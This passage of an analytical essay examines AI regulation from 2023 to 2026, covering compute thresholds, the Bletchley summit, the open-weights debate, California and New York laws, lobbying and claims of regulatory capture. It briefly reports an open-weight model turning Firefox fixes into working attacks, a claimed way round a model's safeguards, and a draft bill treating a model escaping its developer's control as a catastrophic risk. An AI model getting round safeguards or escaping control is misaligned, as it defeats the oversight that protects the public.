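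The usual reply is that compute can be measured before training. A developer knows how many chips it has booked and for how long, but it cannot test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The order's cluster reports would have helped, because the smallest reportable cluster would need about twelve days at its theoretical top speed to perform 10^26 operations. Compute is also a better indicator of capability than lines of code are of danger. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks.

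The reply justifies using compute to decide who must report or run tests. It is a much weaker reason for using compute to decide who may release a model, because the tests exist by then. The threshold would also need regular revision, which the order provided for. No model exceeded it in 2023, but Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

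### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

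The Bletchley Declaration warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. The governments that signed it agreed to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but imposed no duty on any company. The text does not mention open models or licences.

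On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten governments and the European Union went further and joined companies in a plan to test the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The plan was also voluntary, and China was not part of it. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Meta and the French start-up Mistral AI, both of which published model weights.

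The chair's summary records a debate about open models, in which participants said that such models might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes from the roundtables, gives more detail. The group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release, and called for a discussion to balance this against the benefits for research. Another group, led by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, warned of the concentration of power seen with the internet and suggested discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly". Licensing and open models were on the agenda of the roundtable on national policy, but neither appears in its published summary.

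The summit came closest to licensing with a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The chair listed this among several "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. Critics who expected a ban on open models had some reason to watch that list, but the summit adopted nothing that would have stopped Meta or Mistral from publishing a model.

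### The case for openness

On 31 October, the day before the summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a reply, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The statement accepted that people can misuse open models, but said they can misuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition, and said that open models lower the barriers for new developers.

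Ng and LeCun signed, as did people from Mistral, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, all of whom had a commercial interest in open models. Many other signers had no obvious interest of that kind, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Narayanan, the Princeton critic of licensing. Some signers had ties to the summit itself. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables, and Jean-Noël Barrot was the digital minister of France, which took part in the summit. The statement acknowledged that its signers disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing it did not commit anyone to opposing every restriction.

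Mozilla's argument about scrutiny draws on open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and maintainers release fixes. People who worry about open weights doubt the comparison. A researcher may discover how to make a model give dangerous answers without anyone knowing how to fix the problem, and people who have already downloaded the old version do not have to install a new one. Attackers can also remove the safeguards, study the weights to find weaknesses, and perhaps teach the model dangerous skills it lacked.

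Those are good reasons for caution with a model that has dangerous capabilities, but they matter less for a weak model and do not address the argument about power. A developer could let selected researchers examine a closed model, which would provide some of the benefit of scrutiny. But the developer would still choose the researchers, and competitors would gain nothing they could build on. How much to restrict open weights therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the models are.

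### Measuring what an open model adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By this measure, a model that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library adds no risk, so withholding it would not make anyone safer.

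*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the six steps of the test. The analyst specifies the threat, then assesses how large the risk and how good the defences would be without open models. The analyst next gathers evidence of the risk that the open model adds, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. They also found that some of the disagreement arose because studies had examined different steps.

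That finding undercut confident claims on both sides. It showed only that studies had rarely made the right comparison, not that open models were safe. Two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

The models have changed more than the evaluations. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before users receive the updated browser, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

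In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the threat here is specific and the evidence is direct. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a published fix, but the model makes this easier and lets more people do it. Defenders can respond by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it. It is harder to judge how much the open model adds to the threat from closed ones. Epoch found that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, so a closed model could presumably have done the same work earlier. The open model therefore adds a lot if the closed model's safeguards mostly work, and little if attackers can easily get round them. In 2023, the Bletchley roundtable on misuse judged that GPT-4 and comparable models made attacks only "slightly easier". Evidence since then has changed the answer for cyberattacks, but it does not settle the matter for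 biological weapons.

The test can also miss cumulative effects. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add little but together add a great deal. The 2026 framework points out that a comparison on the day of release cannot account for later fine-tuning. It recommends new evaluations when the model or its use changes, and the most intensive checks for an open model that surpasses the best closed models.

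### From the executive order to state law

The order's consultation on open weights ended in July 2024 with a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The report advised the government not to restrict open weights at that point, but to gather evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* noted that no publicly known model had yet reached the order's threshold. The NTIA's advice was close to the best result open-weight developers could have hoped for, though many of them had been suspicious of the process.

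President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement therefore ended a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the general threshold. Companies may have had to report plans for such models, but the order was never tested on a large open release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Trump's Order 14409, from 2026, expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models but did not introduce formal licensing.

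The 10^26 figure survived in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that many operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* stated that no current model met this definition, but by Epoch's estimate Grok 3 had already exceeded the threshold more than fourfold. The law requires developers to publish safety information, which open-weight developers can do, and does not make them ask for permission. It also dropped several provisions of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed. One was a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which an open-weight developer could not have met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that critics had called this duty a barrier to open-source development.

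SB 53 adds a second test, based on revenue. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed limiting the term "large developer" to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million. Companies above both thresholds must publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Those that meet only the compute test have lighter transparency duties, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly.

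New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm O'Melveny observed that both measures regulate only the leading developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

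A revenue threshold answers the charge about small developers more directly than a compute threshold can. The invented compliance cost of $5 million per model would be 1 per cent of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 25 per cent for a newcomer with $20 million. A compute threshold alone would give that newcomer no relief if it had raised enough money to train a frontier model. Under a revenue threshold, it would have only the lighter duties until its sales grew. A non-profit that gives its models away might never have the full duties. Meta would get no relief because its revenue is too high.

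Basing the full requirements on a developer's sales leaves a gap in safety, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on those sales. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has many customers. Lawmakers worried mainly about catastrophe would want that start-up to meet the full requirements, while those worried mainly about competition would not. California and New York accepted some of the risk to keep the burden on the largest companies.

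## What the companies lobbied for and whom the rules reached

The critics of 2023 predicted what companies would lobby for, and by late 2026 those predictions could be checked against the record. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this test, a good law is not capture, even if a company lobbied for it and profits from it.

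The test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held the interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry might get weak rules or none, the opposite of what Ng and LeCun had alleged. This could happen, for example, through an exemption for particular companies, or through a law that moved duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it.

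Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hurt competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory moats because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the price keeps most newcomers out anyway. That is a fair answer for closed frontier models, though a weaker one for Meta, which could afford the training run but could not recall a model after publishing its weights.

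A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to turn the company's existing practices into law. The company then has to spend little more to comply, while its competitors must catch up. This closely resembles the 2023 accusation, but it was one person's view of what companies might want.

Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues. They also questioned the sincerity of corporate accusers, such as Andreessen and LeCun, whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests.

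In 15 interviews, the interviewees said companies gain influence by agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. A company can do this by telling Congress that regulation would give China the lead, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers later use as a template. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. Nine interviewees mentioned companies' control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

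Wei and colleagues cite lobbying figures for 2023 that show a large industry advantage. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in a year, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI registered by senior European Commission members were with industry. These figures don't show what anyone asked for, but one congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

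The researchers chose interviewees partly by convenience and referral. They also showed each one a list of ways to gain influence before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Seventeen interviews can show that informed people outside the companies mostly did not share the 2023 accusation, but not that it was false.

### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

A month after Altman asked the Senate for licences, Perrigo (2023) published documents in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* showing that OpenAI had privately sought lighter duties in Europe. The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and some drafts would have put general-purpose models in that class by default. OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper in September 2022, arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google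 had argued similarly, wanting the heaviest duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use.

OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work. It wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting exam questions and job descriptions, and freedom to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and contained an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's safety goals.

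The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headline suggests. OpenAI wrote it eight months before the Senate hearing, about GPT-3, which was trained with roughly 1/300 of the computation in the 10^26-operation threshold. Someone could want light rules for GPT-3 and a licence for a far more capable successor. But Altman was still complaining in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

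This episode counts against the 2023 accusation, because OpenAI asked European lawmakers to drop a proposed rule that was demanding and had high fixed costs. It supports the broader suspicion that the company wanted regulation in general but disliked specific rules. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry, with many companies much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

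In the autumn of 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found the open-weight developer Mistral, campaigned for a provision that would exempt the company. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently cited him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models. The EU's final AI Act kept binding rules but excused open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In February 2024 Mistral launched its strongest model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

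Mistral's campaign was nearly the reverse of the 2023 accusation, because a newcomer used political connections to loosen the rules. Whether the exemption counts as capture depends on whether it was bad policy. Someone who thinks open models make AI safer would call it good policy, even though Mistral acted out of self-interest.

### Money behind open models, and behind safety

By the end of 2023, open models had organised support from wealthy companies. In December, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI development, including to policymakers. AMD, Intel and Hugging Face joined, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. With such large companies backing open models, it is hard to describe the dispute as one between rich incumbents and a community of volunteers, though the Alliance is not evidence of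 what OpenAI wanted.

The same month, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, announced that the firm would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another of the first backers. Two years after Andreessen's essay about bootleggers, his firm and Brockman were funding the same campaign against strict rules. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation, though Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's.

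Critics also objected to the influence of donors worried about catastrophe. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention to distant risks and to licensing, which would help OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation had ties to both companies and had pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for holding a particular view of AI or tell them which policies to pursue.

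Staff paid by a foundation can affect what a senator reads, even if nobody gives them instructions. But technology companies had a similar channel of influence. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others helped pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. Neither arrangement produced a licensing law, so the dispute over funding does not settle the accusation.

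### Who backed SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, made the companies take a position on an actual safety bill. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down, but they would not have needed a licence. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but developers of open models still feared liability for what other people did with modified versions.

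OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law might drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta said the bill would discourage the release of open models. Anthropic asked for amendments, including an end to the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Ng campaigned against the bill because it regulated the technology rather than its applications. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and signed a letter with two other professors that called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone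 used them for something risky.

SB 1047 is the best piece of evidence against the 2023 accusation. Its threshold matched the one that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for licensing, which critics had said would protect OpenAI. Yet when this milder version came close to becoming law, OpenAI lobbied to stop it. A defender of the accusation could reply that OpenAI wanted federal rules, not Californian ones, to shield it from competition, and its stated preference for federal law fits that reading. The simpler explanation is that the bill would have cost OpenAI money and exposed it to lawsuits while leaving most startups alone.

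These positions also bear on whether the warnings about AI were sincere. Hinton and Bengio supported a binding rule when one was proposed, as their warnings implied they should. Anthropic gave qualified support to a bill that would have bound it. OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony, though a person can fear a danger and still dislike a particular bill. If the bill was good policy and industry pressure led to its veto, the veto would meet Wei and colleagues' test for capture, but by companies that wanted less regulation.

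### Altman changes his position

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed licences, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By then, Trump had taken office promising less regulation, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price.

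Altman may never have meant the 2023 proposal, or he may have meant it and later changed his mind or adapted to a new government. The testimony does not show which. He gave up licensing just when an open model had become a serious threat, which fits poorly with the theory that its purpose was to hold back open models. But a US licence would have bound OpenAI more tightly than a company in Hangzhou, so by then it would have been a poor way to do that.

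### A licensing system that nobody legislated

The US government came closest to licensing in 2026, without a new law. Trump's Order 14409, signed on 2 June, disclaimed any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Lawfare described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the risk was no different from that of other models on sale. Tech Policy Press reported that Commerce later let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without an export licence. Both models were fully back by July.

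OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Altman called the restriction "bad news". Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which he wrote for Lawfare. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

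Critics in 2023 expected licensing to burden small developers and spare the leaders. In June 2026 it fell on two of the leaders, neither of which had asked for it. This counts against the critics' claim about who would bear the burden. Some people in the industry began to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

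The question of industry influence remains open. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Amazon develops rival models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so the order could both help and hurt its business. The Center for American Progress worried that a president who approves releases in secret could favour one company by clearing its model and holding back a competitor's. Howard had feared something similar in 2023.

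### Open weights after Kimi K3

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument over open models. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models were "effectively ungovernable" and would discourage investment in AI. If customers can download a model almost as good as the best one, a closed developer has trouble earning back what it spent on training. Ball also suggested that the government could get regulated businesses to stop using Chinese models without banning them, by warning that the models might contain backdoors.

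David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, agreed that Ball was posturing for restrictions on a cheaper rival, but was just as suspicious of Sacks. Sacks reportedly held nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI and had long opposed regulation.

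Ball's post gives the 2023 accusation some support. Ball, an OpenAI employee, explained how open models hurt closed companies and how a government might scare customers away from open models. OpenAI had also urged the US government in March 2025 to consider restrictions on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. But Ball wrote that he might be fine with the release of a model as risky as K3, and he was predicting a policy rather than lobbying for it. OpenAI had also released open-weight models in August 2025. Sacks's charge about what the laboratories want therefore remains unproven.

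Within a week Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations had published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signers accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signers. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

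Microsoft's signature is the most informative, because the company had backed licensing in 2023. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a licence need not ban open models, but the company's emphasis had clearly changed. Its business had changed too. Microsoft rents out computing power on which customers run open models, and Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of such models would raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. The letter supports the view that companies' policies follow their commercial interests. It also counts against the idea of a lasting alliance of large companies against open weights, since most of the supposed members signed it.

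### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such danger within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

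Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June, but agreed to rewrite part of it.

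Anthropic had an honest reason to want limits on the government's power, because it had just lost two products to an order it thought unjustified. It also had a commercial reason, and the draft serves both. The evaluations might burden a smaller frontier developer more than Anthropic, and this is the only way the bill resembles the moat that critics described in 2023. Its high bar for blocking a model has the opposite effect, because it protects every developer who wants to release one, including Anthropic's competitors.
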